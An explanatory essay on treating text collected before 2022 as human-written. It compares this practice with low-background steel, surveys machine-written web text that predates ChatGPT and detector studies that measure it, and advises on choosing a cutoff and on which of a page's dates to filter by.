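# Using Pre-2022 Collection Dates to Identify Human-Written Training Text

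## What the date rule claims and where the steel comparison comes from

The date rule treats text as human-written if it was collected before a cutoff near the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. People who follow the rule usually set the cutoff at that date or, more cautiously, at 1 January 2022, and exclude anything collected later. ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser use a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to continue text from a very large body of examples. Much of the text LLMs have produced since then is online alongside human writing, usually without a label.

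Language models learn largely from text collected from the web. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves each page it visits. Other programs then strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates and keep the plain text. It is too late to crawl the web as it was in 2021, but people who want text from that time can usually get it from stored copies. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs large crawls at regular intervals and publishes each one as a snapshot, a stored copy of many pages that anyone can download. The Internet Archive, a digital library, runs the Wayback Machine, where a visitor enters a web address and chooses among the copies saved over the years. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, put the Wayback Machine's holdings at more than one trillion pages and complained that The New York Times had begun to block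 the Archive's crawlers. Such blocks reduce what the Archive can save now, but they do not remove the pre-2022 copies that the date rule depends on.

Developers want human-written text because they worry about what happens when a model learns from the output of earlier models. Rare words and unusual constructions disappear first, because the earlier models produced too few of them, and the loss compounds with every round. The researchers who named this effect model collapse described it on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of a computer-security group at the University of Cambridge. They predicted that scraping the web would become a worse way to train new models, which would favor firms that had already scraped it, and they reported that AI start-ups were scraping the Internet Archive heavily. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, in the Harvard Journal of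 Law & Technology, takes up the same worry and considers access to human-generated text as a legal matter. Linguists want human-written text so that they can count how often people use a word. If their sample includes text from a chatbot that overuses the word, the count will overstate how often people use it.

### Two premises

The date rule infers "a person wrote this" from "this copy is from 2021", and that inference requires two premises to be true. The dating premise is that the stored words existed by some date *t*. The scarcity premise is that almost nothing on the web at *t* was machine-written, meaning produced by any program, including templates, word-swapping software and machine translation as well as LLMs.

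Either premise can fail while the other holds. Suppose a crawler stored a shop's website in 2021 and nobody has changed the copy since. The dating premise holds, but if the shop filled in its ten thousand product descriptions from a template, a program wrote that text. Now suppose people wrote every word on the web in 2015, and someone collects a page from today's web with "2015" printed at the top. If the page's owner generated it last year, the scarcity premise is still true of 2015, but it doesn't apply to this page.

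A little arithmetic shows how the two failures add up. Let *e* be the share of a collection that is really later than the cutoff, let *a* be the machine-written share of the text with correct dates, and let *b* be the machine-written share of the late text that slipped in. The machine-written share of the whole collection is then

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b*.

If every date is correct, *e* is zero and the machine-written share of the collection is *a*. That share is *e* × *b* if people wrote everything before the cutoff, because *a* is then zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of the correctly dated text is machine-written, 5 per cent of the collection is late, and programs wrote 40 per cent of the late text. Just under 3 per cent of the collection is then machine-written, and about two thirds of that comes from the bad dates. In this case, moving the cutoff back a few years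 to get a cleaner collection would address the smaller part of the problem.

### Three dates on one page

The dating premise is about words that "existed by" a date, but a web page can have several dates. Suppose a woman writes a guide to straightening a bicycle wheel in March 2016 and leaves it on her laptop. March 2016 is the writing date, and only she has any record of it. In May 2019 she starts a blog and pastes the text in, and the blog software prints "12 May 2019" above it. That is the declared date, the date a publisher, site or catalogue attaches to its own material. On 8 February 2021 a crawler fetches the page and stores a copy with the time of the fetch, which is the capture date.

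If the archive has kept its records intact, someone who knows nothing else about the stored copy can tell from its capture date that these words existed on 8 February 2021. She can't tell how much earlier they were written. The capture date therefore gives only the latest date on which they could have been written, which is enough for the date rule because the rule only requires the words to be older than the cutoff.

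The declared date gives her no limit on when the text was written. In this story it is an honest record of when the page went up, and it still misses the writing date by three years. The author could have typed in any date, and there are legitimate reasons to choose an earlier one. Willison points out in *Backfill your blog* that no rule stops a person from starting a blog today and filling it with backdated writing from elsewhere, as he did when he relaunched his own blog in 2017. His backdated posts are presumably dated closer to when he wrote them than if he had used the relaunch date. But a reader who sees only the printed date cannot distinguish his practice from that of someone who generates fifty articles this afternoon and dates them 2014.

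The difference between a page's declared date and its capture date matters most when the page changes. If the wheel-straightening author has a chatbot rewrite her text in 2024 but leaves "12 May 2019" on the page, a copy captured that year will have the old declared date with new text, and only the capture date will indicate that the text is new.

### Low-background steel

People who defend or explain the date rule nearly always use a comparison with steel. Steelmakers remove carbon from molten iron by blowing in air or, in a later process that many works adopted, oxygen taken from the air. In July 1945 the United States exploded the first nuclear bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico, and the tests that followed spread radioactive particles throughout the atmosphere. Some, such as cobalt-60, entered the furnaces with the air and stayed in the steel.

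The amounts, which did not matter for a bridge, were a problem for instruments that measure very faint radiation, such as a particle detector or the shielded room in which doctors measure the radioactivity of a patient's body, because the instrument's housing would add a signal of its own. Builders of such equipment therefore looked for steel made before the tests and found it mostly in old warships. Quartz's *The search for a clean slate* gives two examples. A Scottish hospital had radiation-detecting equipment made with steel from the hulls of the fleet that the German navy scuttled at Scapa Flow, Scotland, in 1919. In 1966 a hospital in Illinois got its steel from the decommissioned USS Indiana.

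The shortage eased as above-ground nuclear testing declined. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such tests in 1963, the year the radiation peaked. France and China did not join, but the last above-ground test anywhere was China's in 1980. At the peak, testing added about 0.11 millisieverts a year to a natural background of 2.4; by 2008 this had fallen to 0.005. New steel is now clean enough for most purposes. For the most delicate experiments, Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes custom stainless steel and titanium that can replace steel from salvaged hulls.

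Physicists also prize very old lead, such as lead from Roman shipwrecks, but for a different reason. Fresh lead contains a radioactive form, lead-210, that comes from the ore. Half of what remains decays every 22 years, so practically none is left after two thousand years.

### From metal to text

People applied the comparison to text within weeks of ChatGPT's release. On 21 December 2022, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, asked whether AI had ended the internet's era of low background radiation. In March 2023, John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, set up a website called Low-background Steel to collect pointers to uncontaminated material. Matt Rickard published an essay on the same comparison in June 2023. Graham-Cumming did not mention the site on his blog until 10 June 2025, when he wrote in *Low-background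 Steel* (Graham-Cumming, 2025) that he had forgotten to do so. Business Insider, The Register and Ars Technica ran articles on the idea that month.

It is hard to establish who thought of the analogy first. *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025), an essay by someone who had known Graham-Cumming professionally for years, credits him with it and mentions a tweet on the subject that is no longer online. The Hacker News question is three months older than his site, but without a stored copy of the tweet, nobody can say whether the tweet came before or after the question.

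His site lists sources of text, images and video from before what he calls the explosion of AI-generated content in 2022. Four entries come up most often:

- a dump, meaning a complete downloadable copy, of Wikipedia from August 2022;
- Project Gutenberg, a library of electronic books, most of them old enough to be out of copyright;
- the Arctic Code Vault, an archive of software on film inside a mountain in the far north;
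- wordfreq, Robyn Speer's database of how often words occur in many languages, which Speer no longer updates.

These sources satisfy the dating premise in different ways. The Wikipedia dump was captured in August 2022, so it meets a cutoff of 30 November 2022 but not one of 1 January 2022. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) describes the vault's 188 reels of film, which hold every active public repository (a project's folder of code) as it stood on 2 February 2020, before either cutoff. GitHub also added copies of Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and other sources, all in place by September 2022, so anyone using the earlier cutoff would have to find out when GitHub took each copy. The capture date hardly matters for Project Gutenberg. Even if a volunteer uploaded a Victorian novel last week, the printed edition shows that the text is old. Wordfreq contains only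 word counts, so it is valuable to linguists studying usage before chatbots could affect it, but not to anyone who needs sentences.

In the Hacker News discussion of his post, copied on frontpage, Graham-Cumming wrote that he was not averse to AI content and had wanted to keep track of things that we know humans made. He was also not especially alarmed about model collapse. He recalled that POPFile, an email filter he wrote in the early 2000s, worked well when it retrained on its own decisions as if a person had confirmed them, provided it used only decisions made with fairly high certainty. Another participant observed that developers routinely train small models on the output of large ones, with good results. The POPFile example is weak evidence about language models, because a filter that only sorts messages into categories is much easier to keep reliable than a program that writes. The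 success of small models trained on large ones' output is stronger evidence, and suggests that developers may be able to use a good deal of machine text if they select it carefully. A linguist studying how people write would still need text written by people.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The steel comparison conveys very well that old material has become valuable because nobody can make more of it. But in several respects, it makes a text's date seem more trustworthy than it is.

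Steel made in 1940 contained no bomb fallout when it left the works, and no survey is needed to prove it, because nobody had exploded a nuclear bomb before July 1945. Programs, however, were producing text long before November 2022, so the date rule depends on the premise that such text was scarce until then. That premise, like Graham-Cumming's phrase about an explosion of AI content, is a claim about quantity and has to be checked by measurement. The steel case needs no such premise, which is probably why people who know the rule only through the metaphor tend to overlook it.

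The date of sunken steel is also more durable than the date of a web page. A hull that sank in 1919 is still steel from before 1919 when a diver cuts into it, although a welder who uses rods containing thorium can contaminate it. A website's owner, unlike a shipyard, can replace the old material. GZERO Media's *No, the internet isn’t forever, and that’s a bad thing* gives 100 days as the average time before a web page's content changes, and cites a Pew study in which nearly 40 per cent of the pages that people could view in 2013 no longer existed. An old web address therefore doesn't show that the text now on the page is old. A stored copy is better evidence, provided that one trusts whoever stored it. One participant in the Hacker News thread wished that people had been cryptographically timestamping everything from about 2015. This means computing a short fingerprint from a file and publishing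 it, so that anybody can later recompute the fingerprint and confirm that this exact file existed on that day. Text would then have had a date about as hard to forge as a shipwreck's. No one did this for most of the old web, so the date rule depends on trusting the archives.

Another difference is that new steel became usable again after governments stopped the tests and the fallout decayed, whereas LLM-written text is still increasing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* reports its rapid spread across the internet, and nothing in a machine-written page decays as lead-210 does. The contamination may also extend to text that people write themselves. Willison (2026) recommends an essay by the journalist Jason Koebler, who complains that AI prose has become impossible to avoid and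 has begun to distort the way people write. If Koebler is right, even a page that someone wrote unaided in 2026 can't replace one from 2019 for studying how people wrote before chatbots.

The difference that matters most in practice is that steel can be tested directly. A physicist who doubts the history of a steel plate can measure its radioactivity with a counter, so the metal's age is only a convenient clue. Authorship leaves no such trace in a text. The alternative is a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether an LLM wrote a passage. An early one shows how well and how badly detectors can perform.

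In *GPT-Sentinel*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023) had the model behind ChatGPT rephrase 29,395 web texts, paragraph by paragraph, then trained detectors to tell the rephrased versions from the originals. On texts not used in training, the better detector caught 98.7 per cent of the LLM-written texts and wrongly flagged 2.8 per cent of the human-written ones. When tested on output from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it caught only 3.3 per cent of the GPT-2 texts and flagged 5.9 per cent of the human texts in the same test, which is worse than chance. A detector built for GPT-2 caught 92.6 per cent of that model's output but only 13.2 per cent of the ChatGPT paraphrases. Chen and colleagues attributed their detector's failure to differences between the two models' prose and to the fact that GPT-2 had written freely, while ChatGPT had rephrased articles by people. A detector that misses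 some models' output is little help in finding human-written text, much as a radiation counter that missed the fallout from some bombs would have been little help in choosing steel for hospital equipment.

The same paper is also an early example of research that relied on the date rule. Training a detector requires text known to be human-written, and Chen and colleagues took theirs from OpenWebText, a public collection of pages linked in Reddit posts that received at least three votes. Their only stated reason for treating all of it as human-written was that the collection dated from 2019, which made it "improbable" that an algorithm had generated the text. That is a reasonable assumption for LLM output, since few people had access to language models in 2019 and the three votes suggest that some readers found each page worthwhile. But the claim covers text from any algorithm, and a 2019 date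 does not make templated or machine-translated text improbable.

Chen and colleagues' detector could not have shown afterwards whether OpenWebText contained machine-written pages. It had learned what human writing looks like from OpenWebText, and they calculated its false-positive rate on the assumption that everything in OpenWebText was human. If a few hundred pages had been machine-written, the detector would have learned to classify them as human, and Chen and colleagues would have counted any it did flag as false positives.

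## Choosing the cutoff: machine-written text that predates ChatGPT

As far as anyone can measure, language models had written very little of the web by the end of 2021. But simpler programs had been filling web pages for two decades, and in some languages they probably produced a large part of the text. An earlier cutoff removes the little that language models had written but leaves most of the text from simpler programs.

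### Spam, templates and bots

Spammers used many of the early text generators. Sites that show advertisements earn money when search engines send them visitors, and search engines need text to match against, so from the early 2000s spammers used programs to produce that text. A Markov-chain generator records which words followed each short run of words in some sample text, then builds new text by picking each next word at random from that record. The result makes sense for a few words at a time but not as a whole. Word-swapping software, which its users call a spinner, replaces words in a person's article with synonyms so that a search engine won't recognise the copy.

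Counts of such pages are hard to come by, but Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, give an idea of what was online. They scored a random sample of 500 million English pages from Common Crawl with a detector that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 output, then looked by hand at the pages in the top 0.01 per cent. Some seemed to have been translated from English into another language and back. Others belonged to sites that sell essays to students, strung search keywords together, or were pornographic pages with long paragraphs of hidden nonsense. One of the bad pages they print drops phrases like "moringa tea lose weight" into what reads like a poorly translated adventure story.

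These scores can't be used to work out how much of the web was machine-written, because a page of jumbled words and a page by a careless human can both score badly. The detector was right 85 per cent of the time on a test set split evenly between human and GPT-2 text, and errors at that rate could mean tens of millions of false alarms in a sample of 500 million pages. Bahri and colleagues used the scores to measure how badly a page was written, and they worked quite well for that. Two people rated the language quality of 105 long pages without knowing the scores, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the scores. The study does establish that machine-written spam was on the web before 2021, and roughly what kinds.

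Templates produced much cleaner prose. A program with a table of facts and a stock of sentences can write a correct article about every row. In 2002 a bot called Rambot used census tables to add about 30,000 articles on American towns to the English Wikipedia. Lsjbot, written by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, did the same with databases of species and places. By the middle of 2014 it had produced about 2.7 million articles in Swedish and two Philippine languages, Cebuano and Waray. The Associated Press began to automate its reports on company earnings in 2014 and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. None of this text is spam, so a filter that removes badly written pages will keep it. Graham-Cumming's advice to use a Wikipedia dump from August 2022 is good for English but not for Cebuano, because Lsjbot wrote most of the Cebuano Wikipedia.

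### Machine translation

Translation software is probably the largest source of machine-written text from before ChatGPT. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal et al., 2024) notes that free translation has been available online since late 1997. Anyone who owns a website can use it to publish the same page in thirty languages.

Thompson and colleagues looked for traces of this in an existing collection of sentence pairs, each one sentence in two languages. The pairs came from 32 Common Crawl snapshots collected between December 2017 and February 2020. They merged pairs that shared a sentence, so that "hello" and "hola" joined "hello" and "olá" in one group covering English, Spanish and Portuguese. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. They used software to estimate the quality of the translations, and the estimates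 fell steadily as the number of languages rose. The average score was 74.5 for sentences in only two languages and 68.3 for those in eight or more. Sentence length didn't explain the difference. They concluded that machines had made most of the translations in the larger groups.

Of the sentences in the collection, 57.1 per cent belonged to groups of three or more languages. The collection includes only sentences that have a translation, and most sentences have none, so this figure is not the machine-translated share of the web. Each group also includes the original, which a person may have written. In the underlying snapshots, 9.4 per cent of distinct English sentences and 17.5 per cent of distinct French sentences had at least one translation, counting both originals and translations.

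The problem is worst in languages with little text online. In the ten languages with the least text in the collection, a translated sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, against 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation produced a large fraction of all web text in such languages, if translation software supports them, but nobody labelled the sentences to confirm this. The data may also exaggerate the fraction, because the program that matched the sentences is more likely to select machine translations than human ones, and a crawler that follows links will often go from a page to its own translations. Some independent support comes from the makers of ParaCrawl, another collection of translated web text, who told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for recognising popular translation plug-ins could remove most of their material in less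 common languages.

English is less affected because machine translation is mostly from English into other languages. Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 short English sentences that also existed in at least seven other languages. The vast majority came from low-quality articles, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners, that showed no sign of being translations. Publishers had apparently produced them in English to attract advertising, then used software to translate them into the other languages.

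Patents are an exception. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents that Google researchers had filtered from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The website that supplied the most text was Google Patents, which uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in another language. That figure is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, since some offices also accept a translation from the applicant. Machine-translated patents easily pass C4's filters, which require at least five sentences and text that a classifier considers at least 99 per cent likely to be English. Some of the older patents had also been converted from scanned pages by text-recognition software before they were translated. A collector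 who went by the filing date would mistake a machine translation of a 1985 Japanese patent for English text that a person wrote in 1985.

### Language models before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, released only its smallest version at first, and published the full model that November. The company watched for abuse and, in a passage that Bahri and colleagues quote, reported no evidence of "direct misuse in publicly-accessible forums". This is weaker evidence about the web at large than about the forums OpenAI watched. Bahri and colleagues found a burst of low-quality pages at the beginning of 2019 and suggested that better technology for generating text might explain it. GPT-2 is an unlikely cause, because hardly anyone could have used it by then. Their detector also reacts to spam and bad translation, so the burst could reflect a change in either.

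GPT-3 is the more serious candidate. OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020, initially to developers admitted from a waiting list. In March 2021 the company said that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that it was generating 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate, it produced about as much text every five weeks as C4 contains (156 billion words and punctuation marks). But OpenAI's figure includes text that was never published. Much of it went to players of text games, people chatting with a program, and drafts that were discarded. Some certainly reached the web. By 2021, Copy.ai and Jasper were selling marketers product descriptions and blog posts written with GPT-3, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November of that year. More LLM-written text probably went online in 2022 than in 2021, even before ChatGPT, but we can't estimate how much from OpenAI's figure.

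### Five million pages, 2019 to 2026

The most thorough attempt to measure LLM-written text across the whole period is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. For each snapshot, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a domain, and drew 20,000 domains. They oversampled prominent sites to have enough of them, then reweighted the results to match the crawl. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

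A page counted as AI-generated if a language model had written or edited text on it. That definition excludes spinners, templates and, on the usual reading, translation software. The open version of Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples of human and LLM-written text, scored every page. A second detector, Binoculars, scored only pages containing English, using a measure of how predictable the text is to a pair of language models. A statistical model then corrected the flags for detector error.

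Visokay and colleagues used the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 as controls to find out how often the detectors err on ordinary web pages. They had set the open detector to flag 1 per cent of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only control pages and 28.5 per cent of the bilingual ones, where Common Crawl had found English and another language. Among the English-only pages, the rate was 5.2 per cent on .com sites, 3.4 per cent on .gov and 2.2 per cent on .edu. Flagged pages clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was responding to something in a site's layout rather than to the writing.

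After the correction, the estimate for August 2026 is that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The kinds of site differ a good deal:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The share was 32.8 per cent for pages only in English and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

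The 95 per cent interval around the overall figure is narrow, from 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, but it depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates changed only once after 2021. When Visokay and colleagues assumed no change, the estimate rose to 27.7 per cent, although that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the error rates change between snapshots, the estimate at the end of the series fell between 9 and 22 per cent. "Roughly a quarter" is a fair summary of the favored model's estimate, but the uncertainty is greater than the width of the interval.

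For the date rule, this figure estimates *b*, the machine-written share of late text that slips into a collection, counting only text from LLMs. If 5 per cent of a supposedly old collection were really a random sample of the web of August 2026, about 1.2 per cent of the whole collection would have been written wholly or partly by LLMs. The share would be higher if the late pages were newly written, because a 2026 snapshot still contains many pages from earlier years.

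### Flags that count as errors by assumption

The same study's summary puts the share of AI-generated pages at near zero before 2022, but that figure rests on an assumption, so it doesn't prove that the web was clean until then. Visokay and colleagues treat text from models older than GPT-3.5, the family that ChatGPT came from, as negligible, and so they count every flag in the control snapshots as a false positive. They say that GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text but were not widely adopted, and they cite no measurement of that adoption.

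Suppose that one page in fifty had been LLM-written in 2020. The detectors would have flagged many of those pages, the flags would have counted toward the estimated error rate, and the model would have corrected the later snapshots too much. The 2026 figure would then be too low, as Visokay and colleagues acknowledge. That error does no harm if the aim is to show that AI text has increased. But the low figure for the years before 2022 was largely an input to the model, so using it to support the date rule is circular.

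Checking with a better detector partly avoids this circularity. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the company that made the open one, on 670 pages from each control snapshot, or 20,100 pages in all. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which the open detector had flagged.

This result doesn't depend on assuming that old pages were written by humans. The overlaps between detectors that Visokay and colleagues report imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87 per cent of the LLM-written texts in a large English test collection. If one control page in 200 had contained text of the kind it recognises, it should have flagged nearly 90 pages, but it flagged only two. This is the best evidence so far that text resembling the output of recent language models was rare on the web before 2022. Pangram's maker gave the researchers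 free use of the product, but they state that the company directed none of their decisions and did not see the work before release.

Pangram 4 may not recognise older kinds of machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues tested it mostly on models from 2023 and later, and report no separate result for GPT-2. Chen and colleagues' detector missed nearly all GPT-2 text, so a detector that works on newer models may not work on older ones. Pangram 4 also wasn't tested on machine translation or spun articles. Spun articles are human-written articles with some of the words changed, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector of LLM prose to flag them. If it doesn't, Pangram 4 would flag almost nothing whether the control pages contained a little spun text or a lot.

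Thompson and colleagues used snapshots up to February 2020, and the control period begins in January 2019, so the two studies' crawls overlap by more than a year. Thompson and colleagues found a lot of machine translation, yet Pangram 4 flagged only two of the 20,100 pages in the control sample. The most likely explanation seems to be that Pangram 4 doesn't flag the output of older translation software. The sample may also have included few machine-translated pages, because only 4,724 of its pages contained no English.

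Visokay and colleagues' other piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because it relies on Binoculars, which did poorly on real web pages. The open detector and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million control pages containing English, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected by chance. If the control snapshots had contained much LLM-written text, one would expect more overlap than chance predicts. But the model estimated Binoculars' sensitivity in the control period at 4.6 per cent, close to its false-alarm rate, so the two detectors would rarely have flagged the same page even if an LLM had written it.

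The study's model estimates that between 0.8 and 4.9 per cent of pages were AI-generated in 2019, depending on the PageRank tier, even though GPT-2 had barely appeared and the researchers expected almost no AI text. The estimates are above zero because the researchers did not fix the share at zero. They gave the model a starting guess of about 1 per cent for long English-only pages on .com sites in the earliest snapshot, then adjusted it to fit the data. The model can attribute a flag either to detector error or to real AI text. It lets the error rate vary with a page's language, length, tier and type of domain, but only in a fairly simple way. In every category, the open detector flagged more control pages than the fitted error rate could explain, and the model counted the excess as AI text. Binoculars was too weak a detector to correct this.

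So the 4.9 per cent is most likely detector error that the model could not account for, rather than evidence of machine-written text in 2019. Pangram 4 flagged about 0.01 per cent of pages in the same period. The same caution applies to the model's estimate for the end of 2021, which is about 1.9 per cent (the August 2026 figure minus the rise since then).

### 2019, January 2022 or November 2022

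All of the usual cutoffs will admit template text, spam and machine translation. They differ in how much LLM-written text they admit and how much human writing they exclude.

| Cutoff | LLM-written text it admits | Human writing it gives up | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2019 | Practically none | Almost four years before ChatGPT | Reference samples that even a little GPT-2 or GPT-3 text would spoil |
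| 1 January 2022 | Some GPT-2 text, and GPT-3 text from developers and copywriting services | Eleven months before ChatGPT | Training data and word counts |
| 30 November 2022 | All of that, plus whatever GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 added during 2022 | None before ChatGPT | Before-and-after comparisons, and subjects where 2022 matters |

The case for a cutoff of 1 January 2019 is strongest when someone needs human writing to train or test a detector, as Chen and colleagues did. Mislabelled pages do the most harm in that work, and it seldom needs recent text. The date is six weeks before the announcement of GPT-2, so nobody has to argue about how widely people used it. For other purposes, the cutoff is a serious limitation. A linguist would have no writing about the pandemic to study, and a model trained on the collection would have no information about it.

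An early cutoff does little to exclude older kinds of machine text. Thompson and colleagues' snapshots begin in December 2017, and Lsjbot had written millions of articles by 2014. A collector who wants no program-generated text would do better to exclude certain sources than to choose an earlier cutoff. These sources include patent sites that publish machine translations, Wikipedia editions filled by bots, and pages with traces of a translation plug-in. For text in less common languages, Thompson and colleagues also suggest discarding sentences that have translations in many other languages.

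For most people who want a large body of human-written text, 1 January 2022 is the better of the two later dates, mainly because the Pangram 4 check covers snapshots only up to December 2021. Visokay and colleagues did not run Pangram 4 on the five later snapshots in their series that predate ChatGPT's release. They also treat January 2022 as when the GPT-3.5 models entered circulation, and by then anyone could sign up for GPT-3 without waiting. The LLM-written share may still have been tiny in October 2022, but no comparable check has confirmed this, and avoiding that guess is worth losing eleven months of text.

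The later cutoff makes sense when a study compares two periods and does not need every early text to be human. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) examined whether AI-written posts had replaced human ones in communities where people ask for advice. They used January 2021 to November 2022 as a human-written baseline because it came before ChatGPT, and compared it with January 2024 to November 2025. They took up to 100 posts and 100 comments a month from each community.

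They compare the change in the average detector score in advice communities with the change in hobby communities over the same months, without labelling individual posts as human or AI. Suppose GPT-3 had written 1 per cent of the early posts in both. Both baselines would be off by about the same small amount, so the error would largely cancel. Only a difference between the communities could bias the comparison, and it would have to be sizeable to matter, since they found that AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. They therefore had little reason to discard eleven months of data. The same cutoff would have been harder to defend if they had published the early posts as a collection of guaranteed human writing.

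A cutoff can also be a gap that leaves out an ambiguous period. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, compared the style of abstracts posted from 2014 to 2023 on arXiv, a site where scientists share papers before publication. They left out December 2022 because they reasoned that new technology takes time to spread, so abstracts from that month couldn't be clearly grouped with the old writing or the new. Dropping one month out of 120 removed little data, and they still had 823,798 abstracts in the three disciplines they analysed.

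The gap works for Bao and colleagues because they wanted a clean contrast. A collector who wants only human-written text has no use for text from after the gap and should stop earlier. Even the abstracts from before the gap surely include some writing that has been through software. Bao and colleagues mention that scholars already had Google Translate and Grammarly to improve their English, and two thirds of the abstracts had first authors based in countries where English is not the common language.

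A cutoff of 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, falls partway through a Common Crawl release. Common Crawl labels its releases by year and week, and it collected CC-MAIN-2022-49 from late November to about 10 December 2022. Visokay and colleagues date each snapshot by its midpoint, which puts this one after the launch. The simplest option is to leave it out and end with CC-MAIN-2022-40, collected in September and October. Someone who needs the extra pages can keep those captured before the launch, since the archive records a capture time for each page. The practical difference is small, because few people can have published much ChatGPT text in its first ten days. A cutoff of 1 January 2022 avoids this problem, because CC-MAIN-2021-49 finished in December 2021 and the next crawl began in January.

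## Choosing which date to filter on

A stored web page can come with half a dozen dates, and they often disagree. The cutoff should use the capture date whenever there is one, because the text can be newer than the declared date. A dataset's release date works like a capture date for all its contents, provided nobody has added to the dataset since.

### What each date establishes

Common Crawl publishes an index with a line for each page its crawler fetched. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) reproduces the line for an edition of the XML technical standard on the World Wide Web Consortium's website. The line contains the timestamp 20210613173657, which means the crawler fetched the page at 17:36:57 on 13 June 2021. The consortium published that edition in 2008, so the capture date is about twelve years too late as an estimate of when people wrote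 the text, but it is still early enough for a cutoff of 1 January 2022.

The same line contains the name of the snapshot, CC-MAIN-2021-25. The name gives a less precise date, since week 25 of 2021 began on 21 June, eight days after the crawler fetched this page. The difference matters only for snapshots close to the cutoff. The Wayback Machine puts a fourteen-digit timestamp like Common Crawl's in the address of each copy, and other web archives give the capture time in a header, a line of information sent with the page.

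For news, the capture date is often close to the publication date. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, recovered 281,620 news articles from Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine to fill a gap of about 17 days in a news database. Among articles whose publication time was known to the minute, the median delay before capture was 1.2 hours for Common Crawl and 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine. Other pages may not be captured for years. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) warns that archives commonly store pages long after publication. Late capture makes the filter reject some older text, such as a page from 2019 that nobody stored until 2024, but it never lets in text written after the cutoff.

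Klimin cites evidence that a page viewed through an archive's website can combine HTML stored on one date with data stored on another. Taking text from the stored file itself avoids this problem.

A text's capture date is the date of the copy it was taken from, which may be later than the earliest trace of the page. If an archive first stored a page in 2018 and the collector takes the text from a 2025 copy, the capture date of that text is 2025. The earliest trace is still a reasonable way to date the address. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) describes how to estimate when someone created a page from the date on which a search engine crawled it. *DeGenTWeb* (He et al., 2026), a study of websites filled with LLM-written text, estimates a site's age from the oldest archived copy among its sampled pages.

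A dataset's release date needs similar care. C4's text comes from the April 2019 snapshot, so it is at least that old no matter when someone downloads it. A project that adds text every month under the same name has no single date, so the collector has to find a version from before the cutoff. A late release date is no reason to reject a dataset, because its text may have been collected years earlier. For example, the crawls that Thompson and colleagues analysed in 2024 had ended by February 2020.

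Web servers can send their own date in the Last-Modified header, which is supposed to show when the file last changed. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* reports that about 17 per cent of pages in Common Crawl's August 2019 snapshot had this header, as did about 17 per cent of a sample of 69 million pages from autumn 2023. In the 2023 sample, more than 10 million of these headers gave a date in 2023, and only 1.3 million gave an earlier year. Keeping only pages with a Last-Modified date before 2022 would leave less than 2 per cent of the sample.

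*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) treats most Last-Modified dates as valid but describes two faults, both of which it calls rare. Some servers send the current time with every response, so a page from 2012 looks new and the filter excludes it. Others leave the header unchanged when the text changes, so the filter admits text written after the cutoff. The large number of current-year dates in the 2023 sample suggests that the first fault may have become common, although new and frequently edited pages would produce the same pattern.

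The remaining dates come from the site's owner or its software. A blogging program usually writes the publication date into the page's code, where search engines can read it, and also prints it near the headline. Both copies come from the same database entry, so a match between them doesn't show that the date is correct. The program may also copy the date of the last change into a sitemap, a list of pages that the owner publishes for crawlers.

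News sites often put the date in a page's web address, as in a CNN address that contains 2017/12/09. Site owners rarely change an address because doing so breaks every link to the page. The date is therefore a fairly good clue to when the page first went up, but the text may have changed since.

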